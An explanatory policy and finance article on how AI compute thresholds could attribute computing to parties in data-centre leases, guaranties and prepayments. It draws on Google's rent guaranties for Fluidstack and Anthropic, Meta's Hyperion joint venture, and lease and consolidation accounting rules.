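# Counting leases, guaranties and prepayments toward compute thresholds in AI regulation

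## What compute thresholds measure, and where leases, guaranties and prepayments come in

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) applies. "Compute" can mean computing work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), or the hardware that does the work, measured in operations per second or number of chips. The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

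Many developers train on chips they don't own. They lease the chips, buy computing as a service from a cloud company, or pay in advance for capacity that hasn't been built yet. Often a company with better credit has signed a guaranty, a promise to pay the rent if the developer does not. Besides setting a threshold, drafters have to specify whose total each of these arrangements counts toward, and AI rules do so only in some cases. No AI rule in force appears to explicitly count a guaranty or a prepayment as compute.

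### Training, capacity and spending

A training threshold applies to the operations used to train one model, whoever owns the chips. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the American threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but state laws use the same number.

A capacity threshold applies to the computing power that a person holds, supplies or can access at one time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this from a training threshold. They point out that the same executive order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, and that merely possessing the equipment triggered this duty, since it could be used to train models or to run finished ones. A later American export rule is based on access instead. It requires a licence for chips bound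 for a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the export-control measure of a chip's power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

A spending threshold is an amount of money, such as a year's research budget or the cost of a training run.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the operations in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, capacity is the car's top speed and spending is the fuel bill. A company with 100,000 idle chips can be far over a capacity threshold without having trained anything. Renting chips for a few months can put a company over a training threshold even if it owns none.

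### Why regulators count compute

Lawmakers in most fields use thresholds to decide who must comply with what, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes them as a standard way to spare small firms. Thresholds based on training compute are peculiar to AI. Heim and Koessler defend them with a series of correlations. More training compute goes with lower "loss" (the error in a model's predictions), a regularity researchers call a scaling law. Lower loss goes with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model in more ways and also rely on it more. Because these correlations are loose, they call training compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

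Much of the case for compute thresholds is practical. A developer can estimate the total compute for a training run before it starts, which nobody can do with the results of a capability test. A cloud company can check the total from its own records without seeing the model. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold doesn't apply to universities and small companies.

Critics mostly attack the link between compute and capability, which has weakened. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth doubling the training budget about every nine months, and techniques applied after the main training run improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, in some cases more than twentyfold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research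 centre, note that newer systems also gain ability by computing longer when answering, which a training total leaves out. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing training-compute regime attaches any duty to that later computing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can examine the models properly.

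These objections affect where the threshold should be set and how much should depend on it, but they don't rule out using compute as a filter. The reason for the filter also helps show how to treat leases. If the concern is what a trained model can do, it doesn't matter who owned the chips, because rented chips produce the same model. A capacity threshold addresses what someone could do next, so the right to use a cluster matters much more than owning it. A spending threshold is meant to identify firms that can afford to comply, so it matters whose money is at stake.

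### The arithmetic of a training run

The operations in a run follow from four quantities:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. Take 30,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second (the Commission uses 989 trillion). Suppose they achieve 40% of that peak and run for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Then

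30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP,

just over the American line. The same cluster would pass the European one on its tenth day.

The result is sensitive to the assumed 40% utilisation. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%. At 30% the hundred days yield about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% about 1.3 × 10^26, so the same hardware and contract can fall above or below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%. The cluster's peak capacity, by contrast, is 3 × 10^19 operations per second regardless of utilisation.

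Spending is an even looser measure of computing. The run takes 72 million chip-hours, which would cost about $130 million at $1.80 an hour, the rent that Heim and Koessler assume and call optimistic. They estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, which at that rent would require the chips to work at about 70% of their peak speed. A spending threshold of $100 million would therefore cover only the first run, though the two use practically the same amount of computing.

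The formula does not depend on who owns the chips. The Commission's first term is the number of chips "used or expected to be used". If that number changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results, so a developer that moves from one rented cluster to another halfway through keeps adding to the same total. The Commission's second method does not use hardware figures. For many language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens (fragments of text). A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP whether its developer bought, leased or borrowed the chips.

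### Who holds what

Several companies usually sit between the land under a data centre and the model that comes out of it, and "the lease" can mean different things depending on which two of them signed it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* describes landlords who supply a "powered shell", a building with electricity, where tenants install their own servers and processors. That kind of lease transfers no computing, while a lease of chips does.

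The building, the chips or both often belong to a special-purpose company, which exists to hold one project and carries its own debt. Lenders to such a company look mainly to the project's expected income and much less to its sponsor's balance sheet, as Foley & Lardner's *Financing the Data Center Boom* explains. In one version, which White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* sets out, a large cloud company takes a minority share in a joint venture, a private lender takes the majority, and the venture's subsidiary owns everything down to the servers. The usual division is roughly this, though one company often fills two of the roles:

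| Party | Owns | Pays | Can do with the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Land, building, power connection | Construction costs and the debt on them | House and power them |
| Special-purpose company | The building, the chips or both | Its lenders, out of rent | Lease them out; it seldom runs them |
| Compute provider | The servers, or only a lease of them | Rent, power, debt | Operate them and allot them to customers |
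| Developer | The model, often not the chips | Rent or cloud fees, sometimes in advance | Train and run models, within the contract |
| Guarantor | Nothing by virtue of the guaranty | Nothing unless the developer defaults | Nothing, unless the contract adds rights |
| Lender | A claim on the chips, the building or the shares | The purchase price, at the start | Little until a default, then perhaps seize and sell them |

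One 2026 deal combines nearly all of these arrangements. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes a special-purpose company that buys about a million of Google's TPU chips for $35 billion, mostly with money from the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and leases them to the AI developer Anthropic. Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google, covers about $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Several smaller companies are developing the five sites for the chips, and Google backs the lease payments there, according to The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*. A rule that counted chips by ownership would assign all of them to the special-purpose company, which trains no models. Counting by use would assign them to Anthropic, and counting by financial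 exposure would assign most of them to Broadcom.

Lenders are less passive than the table suggests. According to Skadden's *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025), those who lend to a project's parent company commonly obtain control over its cash, regular information, and a right to refuse material changes to its main contracts. The chips can also be collateral. Nvidia processors secured an $8.5 billion financing for the cloud company CoreWeave, according to CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns*. These powers protect the loan and don't let a bank train a model, but the power to block a contract gives it some control over who else can train one.

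### Which contract moves which number

A lease moves computing capacity from one company to another without changing the number of operations in a training run. Its effect on a capacity threshold depends on whether the rule counts chips a person *possesses* or chips a person can *access*. Under a possession rule, a lease that hands over the machines moves the chips to the tenant's total, while a cloud contract moves none because the provider keeps the hardware. Under an access rule, both contracts add the chips to the customer's total. A rule that covers both possession and access could count the 30,000 chips of the example twice, once for the provider and once for the developer. Double counting may be harmless in a reporting duty, where a regulator can check two reports on one cluster against each other, but it would distort a cap.

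Prepayments matter most for spending thresholds, because they change the year in which the money is spent. In June 2026 The Straits Times reported that Google had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing capacity from October 2026 to June 2029. That is about $30 billion over 33 months, of which less than $3 billion falls in 2026. If Google had paid the whole sum at signing, all $30 billion would have counted toward a threshold on annual cash spending in that year and none in later years, even though the computing was the same.

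A prepayment is also evidence of plans. Erben and colleagues argue that companies do not commit such sums without careful planning, and they suggest that developers give notice once they have settled how much compute a run will get, typically three to four weeks before it begins. A prepayment for capacity may come years earlier, but it is weaker evidence because it shows only that a company will have chips, not how it will use them. Kumar and Manning assume that only 40% of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models for release, falling to 30% in the two years after, with the rest used for serving customers and running experiments. On that assumption, a regulator who counted every prepaid chip as a training chip would greatly overestimate training compute.

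A guaranty adds no computing to anyone's total, but it can show a regulator how the parties are related. Clifford Chance (2026), advising on leases that can earn an investment-grade rating, calls the parent company's guarantee the foundation of the structure. Such a guaranty reveals a corporate family that a rule on affiliates (companies under common control) might count together anyway. A guaranty from an outsider is harder to interpret. CNA's *Banks in talks to lend $15 billion for Anthropic data center* relays a report that Google would guarantee Anthropic's lease and power payments for a planned campus in Texas and receive about 20% of the project in return. That stake would give Google influence but, without further rights, probably not control. According to the same report, Google is limiting its support to the minimum that the lenders required, which looks more like a way to secure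 the loan than an attempt to run the site. Whether a guaranty confers control depends on the terms that come with it, such as shares, vetoes, or a right to take over the lease after a default.

### Ordinary structuring, avoidance and evasion

Most of these arrangements have nothing to do with AI rules. The Decoder reports that Anthropic could not buy the chips because it has no credit rating, and that neither Google nor Broadcom wanted them on its own books.

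Lawful avoidance means openly arranging one's affairs so that a rule, as worded, does not apply, while evasion means using falsehood or concealment to escape a duty that does apply. A developer might lease two clusters from two providers because no single provider has enough chips. It might instead do so to keep each contract under a capacity threshold, which is avoidance if the rule really assesses contracts one by one. If it then tells the regulator that one training run was two, that is evasion. The contracts could be identical in all three cases. An anti-avoidance clause, which disregards arrangements made to stay outside a rule, therefore has to depend on the developer's purpose, and an honest business reason is the natural defence.

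Heim and Koessler list resistance to circumvention as a merit of training compute, since a developer who cuts the operations generally gets a weaker model. Erben and colleagues are more worried, and expect every definition of cumulative compute to reward designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose. Rearranging contracts is easier than cutting operations or finding such a design. A company that splits a lease or moves a payment into January loses no capability, so capacity and spending thresholds depend much more than training thresholds on attribution rules, which treat one person's holding as another's. Evasion is hard to detect under all of these thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it examines rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

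Conduct that looked like lawful avoidance can also be treated later as a breach. From October 2023 American rules barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared free to rent time on them in South-East Asia. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the new export rule as closing a gap. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, says such renting had been unlawful since 2023, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports with surprise. If the bureau is right, a supplier that openly rented out chips in this way in 2024 and kept honest records broke the rule without evading it.

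## Google's guaranties of data-centre leases for Fluidstack and Anthropic

Since August 2025, Google has been guaranteeing the rent of companies that lease data centres from third parties. Its first guaranties supported Fluidstack, a British start-up that builds and runs clusters of AI chips for its customers. By 2026, Google was also supporting leases for Anthropic. One landlord has published its contract with Google, which shows that after a default Google could end up with the data centre as well as owing money.

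### The Fluidstack leases

TeraWulf, an American Bitcoin miner that was moving into leasing data centres to AI companies, signed the first two leases on 13 August 2025. They cover more than 200 megawatts (MW) of "critical IT load", the power available to the computers themselves, at its Lake Mariner campus in New York State, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the American securities regulator. Fluidstack was to pay about $3.7 billion over ten years. Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and received warrants (rights to buy shares, at one cent each) for about 8% of TeraWulf.

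Within days Fluidstack leased a third building of 160 MW. TipRanks reported that Google added $1.4 billion to its guaranty and received warrants for another 32.5 million TeraWulf shares. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) gives totals for the three leases of more than 360 MW, $6.7 billion in contracted revenue and $3.2 billion guaranteed. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which advised TeraWulf, puts Google's resulting stake at about 14%.

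In September 2025 another Bitcoin miner, Cipher Mining, made a similar deal to supply Fluidstack with 168 MW at its Barber Lake site in Texas for about $3 billion over ten years. Google guaranteed $1.4 billion in return for 5.4% of Cipher, as Weiss (2025) reported in Fortune. Cipher Mining's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that if the warrants Google received for this stake were worth less than $430 million just before Google could exercise them, Cipher had to make up the difference in shares or cash. This minimum fee was about 31% of the sum guaranteed, so Cipher must have valued Google's backing highly. In November the parties added 39 MW to the lease, increased the fee Google might have to pay on a default, and raised the minimum value of the warrants to $435 million.

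### Anthropic's leases and Alphabet's total

The tenant in the Fluidstack deals is a compute provider, whereas Anthropic is a developer that leases data centres itself. In Anthropic's $35 billion chip financing, Broadcom backs most of the chip payments and Google backs the rent. A default could leave Google with buildings full of chips that belong to a special-purpose company.

Anthropic's Texas project, at Hubbard, has the same split. Quartz, citing CNBC and Reuters, reports that Google agreed in July 2026 to guarantee four leases and the related power contracts, which depend on a 1.6-gigawatt gas plant at the site. The lenders are providing a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit line, while Broadcom finances the chips separately. Google is also expected to own 20% of the project, has agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and co-develops the chips. It would therefore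 be guarantor, part-owner of the landlord, shareholder in the tenant and supplier at the same site.

Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), reports in its second-quarter accounts that its maximum total exposure on data-centre guaranties rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $43.8 billion at the end of June 2026. Alphabet valued the obligation at $815 million, less than 2% of the maximum, because it would owe the full sum only if every tenant defaulted. Much of the computing capacity had not yet been built. Shah (2026), summarising a report in The Information, puts the guaranties at roughly 2.4 gigawatts across about ten unfinished projects and says none of them had taken effect. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with TeraWulf's contract, under which each guaranty takes effect only when the lease begins.

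The total has since grown. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) gives $48.0 billion at the end of September, with a further $27.7 billion promised. El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros* reports a broader figure of $98.5 billion, which also includes $16.2 billion of energy guaranties and up to $6.6 billion of AI chip systems that customers may sell back. The four amounts add up to exactly $98.5 billion, which is some reassurance because both sources are secondary. Alphabet has also promised up to $10 billion of guaranties for Crux AI, a large Google Cloud customer that it founded with Blackstone and in which it holds a minority stake.

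### What happens when the tenant stops paying

The contract that TeraWulf published is a "recognition agreement" between Google, Fluidstack and Akela, the TeraWulf subsidiary that acts as landlord. If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or fails to pay, Akela must notify Google, which has 30 days to check the facts and choose what to do.

If Fluidstack defaults, Google can let the landlord end the lease and pay a termination fee, up to a maximum set in a schedule, or it can pay the overdue rent and "assume the Fluidstack Lease as the Tenant thereunder". The agreement restricts this choice during the first six years of the ten-year lease, although TeraWulf's covering notice presents it as unrestricted. In that period, Google may refuse the lease only while the installed equipment can draw less than half of the agreed power. Once the equipment can draw at least half, a default would require Google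 to become the tenant and take possession of the data centre.

If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google may also cover the missing rent and postpone its decision. Fluidstack stays in the building, and Akela must pursue Fluidstack for the money and pass on whatever it recovers. During this period Google could be paying the whole rent without any right to use the site.

If Google takes over a lease, it gets the building, power and cooling for the rest of the term, but the chips stay with their owner. Google must also offer continued access to Fluidstack customers that need at least 200 MW of its services and still have equipment on the site. That access lasts for up to twelve months, or until the initial term ends if that comes sooner. Google may therefore have to wait for the space and then supply its own computers.

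If Google paid the fee, it would receive a share of Akela, the landlord, equal to the fee divided by the cost of developing the site. TeraWulf estimates that cost at $8–10 million per megawatt, or about $1.6–2 billion for 200 MW. If a default on both leases cost Google close to the full $1.8 billion, Google could end up owning most of Akela, whose data centre would then have no tenant.

If Akela plans to end the lease over a breach other than non-payment or insolvency, it must give Google 30 days' notice, and Google may take over as tenant but does not have to. According to the agreement's recitals, Google wanted assurance that it "will have the option to assume the Fluidstack Lease". A company interested only in earning a fee for its credit would have little use for that option. Alphabet says that its data-centre guaranties generally allow it to take over the leases after a default, either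 for its own use or to sublet to others.

Others besides Google may be able to take over the leases. Akela signed two further agreements, with unnamed "providers" of property for the site, that also include this right in some circumstances. A regulator trying to work out who might control the capacity after a default would need all of the contracts, but could not rely on their being public. The parties agreed to keep even the existence of the Google agreement confidential unless the law required disclosure or a business need justified it. TeraWulf filed the agreement because it is a listed company, whereas a privately held landlord would usually have no duty to do so.

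### What 168 megawatts could train

The original Barber Lake lease can serve as a measure of what one of these guaranties supports. Assume that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and storage. Then

168,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = 120,000 chips.

That is four times the 30,000-chip cluster used earlier. At the same 40% of peak speed, 100 days of training gives

120,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

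Such a run would pass the European threshold on its third day and the American one on its twenty-fifth. It would still pass both if each chip drew 2 kilowatts, in which case the site would hold 84,000 chips and the run would reach 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Each chip would have to draw nearly 6 kilowatts before the total fell below 10^26. Newer chips generally do more operations for the same power, so the estimate is probably low for a site opening in late 2026.

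The 39 MW added in November would power about 28,000 more chips. Those chips alone could perform 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, just short of the American threshold. Cipher Mining also gives a gross capacity of 244 MW for the original site, and using that figure would inflate the chip count by 45%. Anyone estimating compute from power contracts would have to specify which measure of capacity to use.

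### Whose computing is it?

The answer for the Lake Mariner agreement differs by stage, as this table shows. The entries on ownership and use are partly inferred, because the published contract does not identify Fluidstack's customers or the owner of each machine.

| Test | Fluidstack pays | Google covers rent and delays | Google takes over the lease | Google pays the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of chips | Whoever bought them | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
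| Possession of the building | Fluidstack | Fluidstack | Google | Landlord, now partly Google's |
| Use for training | Fluidstack's customers | Fluidstack's customers | Large customers for up to a year, then perhaps Google | Nobody until a new tenant arrives |
| Financial support | Fluidstack, with Google's promise | Google | Google | Google, in one payment |

Ownership is the least informative test here. The contract provides for machines belonging to Google and to others, so one building could contain several owners' chips. Possession is easier to establish because somebody has to be the tenant. But while Fluidstack is paying, the tenant is a company that runs computers for others. A developer may use the whole site for a training run without being party to the lease, so only the test of use reliably identifies who is training.

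A regulator using a test based on financial support would also have to decide how much computing to attribute to the guarantor. Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of Cipher's $3 billion in expected revenue, or 47%. The regulator could assign Google all 120,000 chips in the example, or 47% of them, about 56,000. The proportional figure would fall over time even if no chips were removed, because Google's exposure, according to Alphabet, declines as tenants meet their obligations.

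The ties between the companies don't settle whether this computing should count as Google's. Google's warrants carried no votes in TeraWulf before Google exercised them, and 14% of the shares would normally be well short of control. Alphabet has also concluded, for its accounts, that it does not direct the activities that matter most to the economic performance of the data-centre companies it supports, but an AI rule could define control differently. The strongest argument for attributing any of this computing to Google is its right to take over the leases, though that right is only conditional before a default.

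### Why the parties wanted a guaranty

The documented reason for Google's guaranties is to make borrowing easier and cheaper. TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion in bonds, the same amount as Google's guaranty. Bloomberg Law's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reports more than $10 billion in orders for the bonds, even though Moody's and Fitch still rated them as junk. Cipher's first bond issue also matched Google's guaranty, at $1.4 billion. If Google pays a termination fee at Lake Mariner, the money goes into an account designated in an agreement with the lenders.

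A later joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack also suggests that Google's guaranties follow the cost of the buildings, which lenders have to finance, and not the rent or the value of the computing. According to Paul, Weiss, the site at Abernathy, Texas, will supply 168 MW for 25 years and bring in $9.5 billion, more than three times the revenue of Cipher's original deal for the same power. Yet Google guaranteed $1.3 billion, slightly less than it did for Cipher. At TeraWulf's estimate of construction costs, 168 MW would cost about $1.3–1.7 billion to build.

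The landlords' savings are harder to establish. Cipher still paid a fairly high 7.125% interest on its bonds, and it gave up shares as well. Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that Google's support gives developers cheaper debt and is also a way for Google to sell more of its own chips. Both motives are commercial, and there is no evidence that any party chose a guaranty to stay below an AI threshold.

### A prepayment in Alphabet's accounts

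Alphabet also prepaid $835 million in the first half of 2026 on leases that had not yet begun, including $201 million in the second quarter. It does not name the sites, but it says its leases that have yet to begin are mainly for data centres. The money probably went toward buildings and power, and Alphabet would still have to equip the sites with chips.

Alphabet reports the $835 million in a note on lease payments, separately from the $840 million of principal it repaid on existing finance leases, which accountants treat much like buying on credit. It expects the prepaid leases to be finance leases too. Its leases that have not yet begun will start between 2026 and 2031, so Alphabet may pay years before it receives a building. A threshold on annual spending would count the entire $835 million in 2026 if it used cash payments, but mostly in later years, after the leases began, if it used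 accounting expenses. A capacity threshold would normally count nothing until the building had chips in it.

Prepayments would also be a poor measure of future leasing for a regulator. Beyond what it has already paid, Alphabet has agreed to pay $85.2 billion on leases that have not yet begun, about 100 times what it prepaid in those six months.

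## Meta's Hyperion lease and the accounting rules on leases

Accountants had to decide who "holds" a leased asset long before AI regulators did. Their rules determine when a company must put an asset it uses but does not own on its balance sheet, and companies have often written contracts to avoid doing so. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how much a company can keep off its balance sheet under the current rules.

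### The Hyperion deal

In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds belonging to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The partners agreed to pay their shares of about $27 billion in development costs, which Meta (2025) says cover the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

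Most of the money for the 2.064-gigawatt campus is borrowed. A holding company called Beignet Investor issued $27.3 billion in bonds to pay for it, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. The investment manager PIMCO was the main buyer.

Meta will lease the whole campus from the venture. The leases start in 2029 and last four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Meta's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 put the rent for the initial term at about $12.31 billion. Perera (2026) points out in *THE CLOCKS ON ONE BUILDING* that the bonds are not due until May 2049. Bondholders are therefore counting on about 20 years of income from Meta, which has promised to pay rent for only four years.

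A residual-value guaranty makes up for much of the difference. For the first 16 years, if Meta ends or does not renew a lease and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the venture any amount by which the property's value then falls below an agreed threshold. The thresholds add up to about $28 billion at first and decrease over time. If the total had fallen to $24 billion when Meta left and the campus was then worth $18 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion, but it would owe nothing if the campus was worth $24 billion or more.

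Google's guaranties cover rent that other companies owe, whereas Meta is guaranteeing the value of a property it will use itself. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits Meta's guaranty with setting off a bidding war among lenders. Clifford Chance, which advised on the financing, classes Hyperion as a deal in which the bonds' rating follows the tenant's credit. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta.

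Meta has since used the structure again in a venture with BlackRock, announced in July 2026, for a data centre in El Paso, Texas. The venture has the same 80/20 ownership, four-year leases that Meta can extend to 20 years, and residual-value guaranties. Meta says that $12.5 billion of debt will fund part of BlackRock's investment. *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Meta raised its planned investment in the Hyperion campus to more than $50 billion in the same month.

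### The older lease tests

From 1976 until the current rules replaced it, the American standard FAS 13 divided leases into two kinds. A tenant recorded a "capital lease" much as if it had borrowed money to buy the asset. For an "operating lease", it recorded only the rent as it came due and disclosed future payments in a note to the accounts.

A lease counted as a capital lease if it met any one of four tests. Two of these depended on whether the tenant would become the owner or could buy the asset cheaply. The other two were numerical: the lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life, or the present value of the minimum payments was at least 90% of the asset's value. (Present value is what future payments are worth today, after discounting for interest.)

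Suppose a machine is worth $100 million and will last 120 months. A 90-month lease met the 75% test, so the tenant had to record it. An 89-month lease did not, and it also fell short of the 90% test if the present value of the payments was $89.9 million. The tenant could keep nearly $90 million of liabilities off its balance sheet by giving up one month's use. Lawyers and bankers made a business of writing such leases. In 2005, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that American listed companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments on operating leases.

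If a tenant gave a guaranty to make up any shortfall below a stated value, FAS 13 added the whole stated value to the minimum payments, even if the tenant was unlikely to have to pay. Tenants therefore capped their guaranties to keep the total just under 90%, or paid an insurer to give the guaranty instead.

### What ASC 842 and IFRS 16 changed

The current American standard, ASC 842, and its international counterpart, IFRS 16, took effect for most listed companies in 2019. Both require a tenant to record nearly every lease longer than 12 months on its balance sheet, with a liability for the rent and an asset for the right to use the property. American companies may still use 75% and 90% as guidelines for classifying a lease, but leases below those thresholds now go on the balance sheet too.

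Tenants now have an incentive to limit how much of a lease counts as a liability, rather than to keep it from counting at all. The liability includes rent for the fixed term and for any renewal that the tenant is "reasonably certain" to choose. Under the American standard, it also includes payments on a residual-value guaranty if they are "probable". In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, a report for the rating agency Moody's, Gonzales and Drake (2026) interpret "reasonably certain" as more than 70% likely. They explain that guaranty payments count only if it is probable that the lease will end and also probable that the property will then be worth less than the agreed amount.

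Meta has recorded no liability for the Hyperion guaranty because it considers payment not probable. Gonzales and Drake don't accuse Meta of misapplying the rules, and they accept that a company can reasonably be unsure about renewing a data-centre lease, since the equipment inside typically lasts four to six years and renewing means deciding whether to buy a new generation of it. They object that a tenant can be likely to renew but not reasonably certain to, in which case neither the later rent nor the guaranty appears as a liability.

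IFRS 16 treats renewals in much the same way, but includes whatever the tenant expects to pay under a guaranty, whether or not payment is probable. Two companies with identical contracts could therefore report different liabilities if one uses American rules and the other international ones.

### A four-year lease with renewals to 20 years

Take a simplified version of Hyperion. The tenant pays $3 billion at the end of each year, close to the average for Meta's initial term, and the rent stays the same on renewal. With a discount rate of 6%, the present value of *n* years' rent is

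$3 billion × (1 − 1.06^−n) ÷ 0.06.

This comes to $10.4 billion over four years and $34.4 billion over 20 years. The guaranty from the earlier example would add a $6 billion payment, worth about $4.8 billion in present value, if the tenant left after four years.

| Tenant's judgment when the lease begins | Liability under ASC 842 |
|---|---|
| Renewal not reasonably certain; guaranty payment not probable | $10.4 billion |
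| Departure after four years and the $6 billion payment both probable | $15.1 billion |
| All renewals reasonably certain | $34.4 billion |

The contract and the building are the same in every row. If a tenant leaves out the renewals, it records 30% of what it would record with them.

Suppose the tenant thinks it has a 60% chance of renewing for a second four years. That is too low to be reasonably certain, and a 40% chance of leaving is not probable, so the tenant records $10.4 billion. But it should expect to pay at least another

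0.6 × $12 billion + 0.4 × $6 billion = $9.6 billion

before discounting, none of which appears in the liability. If it does renew, it adds four more years of rent at that point. It could stay for the full 20 years and never report much more than $10.4 billion at once.

### Enron and the test of control

Lease accounting covers what a tenant owes its landlord. Separate rules determine whether the tenant must also "consolidate" the landlord, which means including the landlord's assets and debts in its own accounts.

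Before 2003, an American company could usually avoid consolidating a special-purpose company if an independent investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, used many such companies to keep debt out of its accounts. One of them, Chewco, needed about $11.5 million of outside equity and raised nearly that much with help from Barclays. But the bank required $6.6 million in cash as security, and a partnership linked to Enron provided it. The security protected much of the investment from loss, so that part did not count as equity at risk, and Chewco failed the 3% test. Correcting this added $628 million to Enron's reported debt for the end of 2000.

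American accounting regulators responded in 2003 with an interpretation called FIN 46, revised later that year as FIN 46R. The new test mostly disregarded who held the shares. A special-purpose company that depended on others to absorb its losses went into the accounts of whoever bore most of its *expected* losses or, if nobody did, whoever stood to receive most of its expected gains. Banks soon got around this too, by selling outsiders a small investment designed to absorb just over half of the expected losses while keeping most of the risk of a severe loss themselves.

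After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators replaced that calculation with a two-part test, now in a standard called ASC 810. A company consolidates a special-purpose company if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the special-purpose company's economic performance, and also bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant. A guaranty helps to meet the second condition but doesn't give the guarantor that power, so even a large guaranty can no longer lead to consolidation on its own, as it could under FIN 46R.

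### Does Meta control Hyperion?

Meta's exposure to Hyperion is easily large enough to be significant. At the end of March 2026, Meta carried its share of the venture at $2.37 billion and put its maximum loss at $45.99 billion. That maximum consists of the $2.37 billion share, the $12.31 billion of rent, the $28 billion guaranty threshold and roughly $3.3 billion that Meta still expects to contribute to the venture.

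The dispute is therefore about whether Meta has power over the decisions that most affect the venture's performance. Meta concluded that these are decisions about "remarketing the data center campus", such as negotiating with new tenants or selling buildings. It says it doesn't have the power to direct these activities, and so does not consolidate the venture.

This has some logic, since the campus's value after Meta leaves is the venture's greatest uncertainty. But remarketing will matter only if Meta leaves, which is largely Meta's choice. Meta also manages the construction and will manage the property. Portfolio.hu's *Zűrös számviteli ügy a Facebook anyacégénél* (2026) reports critics' argument that Blue Owl is purely a financial investor and that the venture depends on Meta's expertise. TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that Meta bears risks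 from delays and cost overruns.

Meta's two judgments are also in tension. When measuring the guaranty, Meta treats a payment after its departure as not probable, but when deciding who controls the venture, it treats what happens after its departure as what matters most. Both can be correct, because an unlikely event can still have the largest effect, but together they keep the guaranty and the venture's debts off Meta's balance sheet.

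Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the decision not to consolidate the venture. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that EY gave an unqualified opinion but listed the decision as a "critical audit matter", a label for questions that require especially difficult judgment. According to Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta*, EY found it especially challenging to judge who controls the venture.

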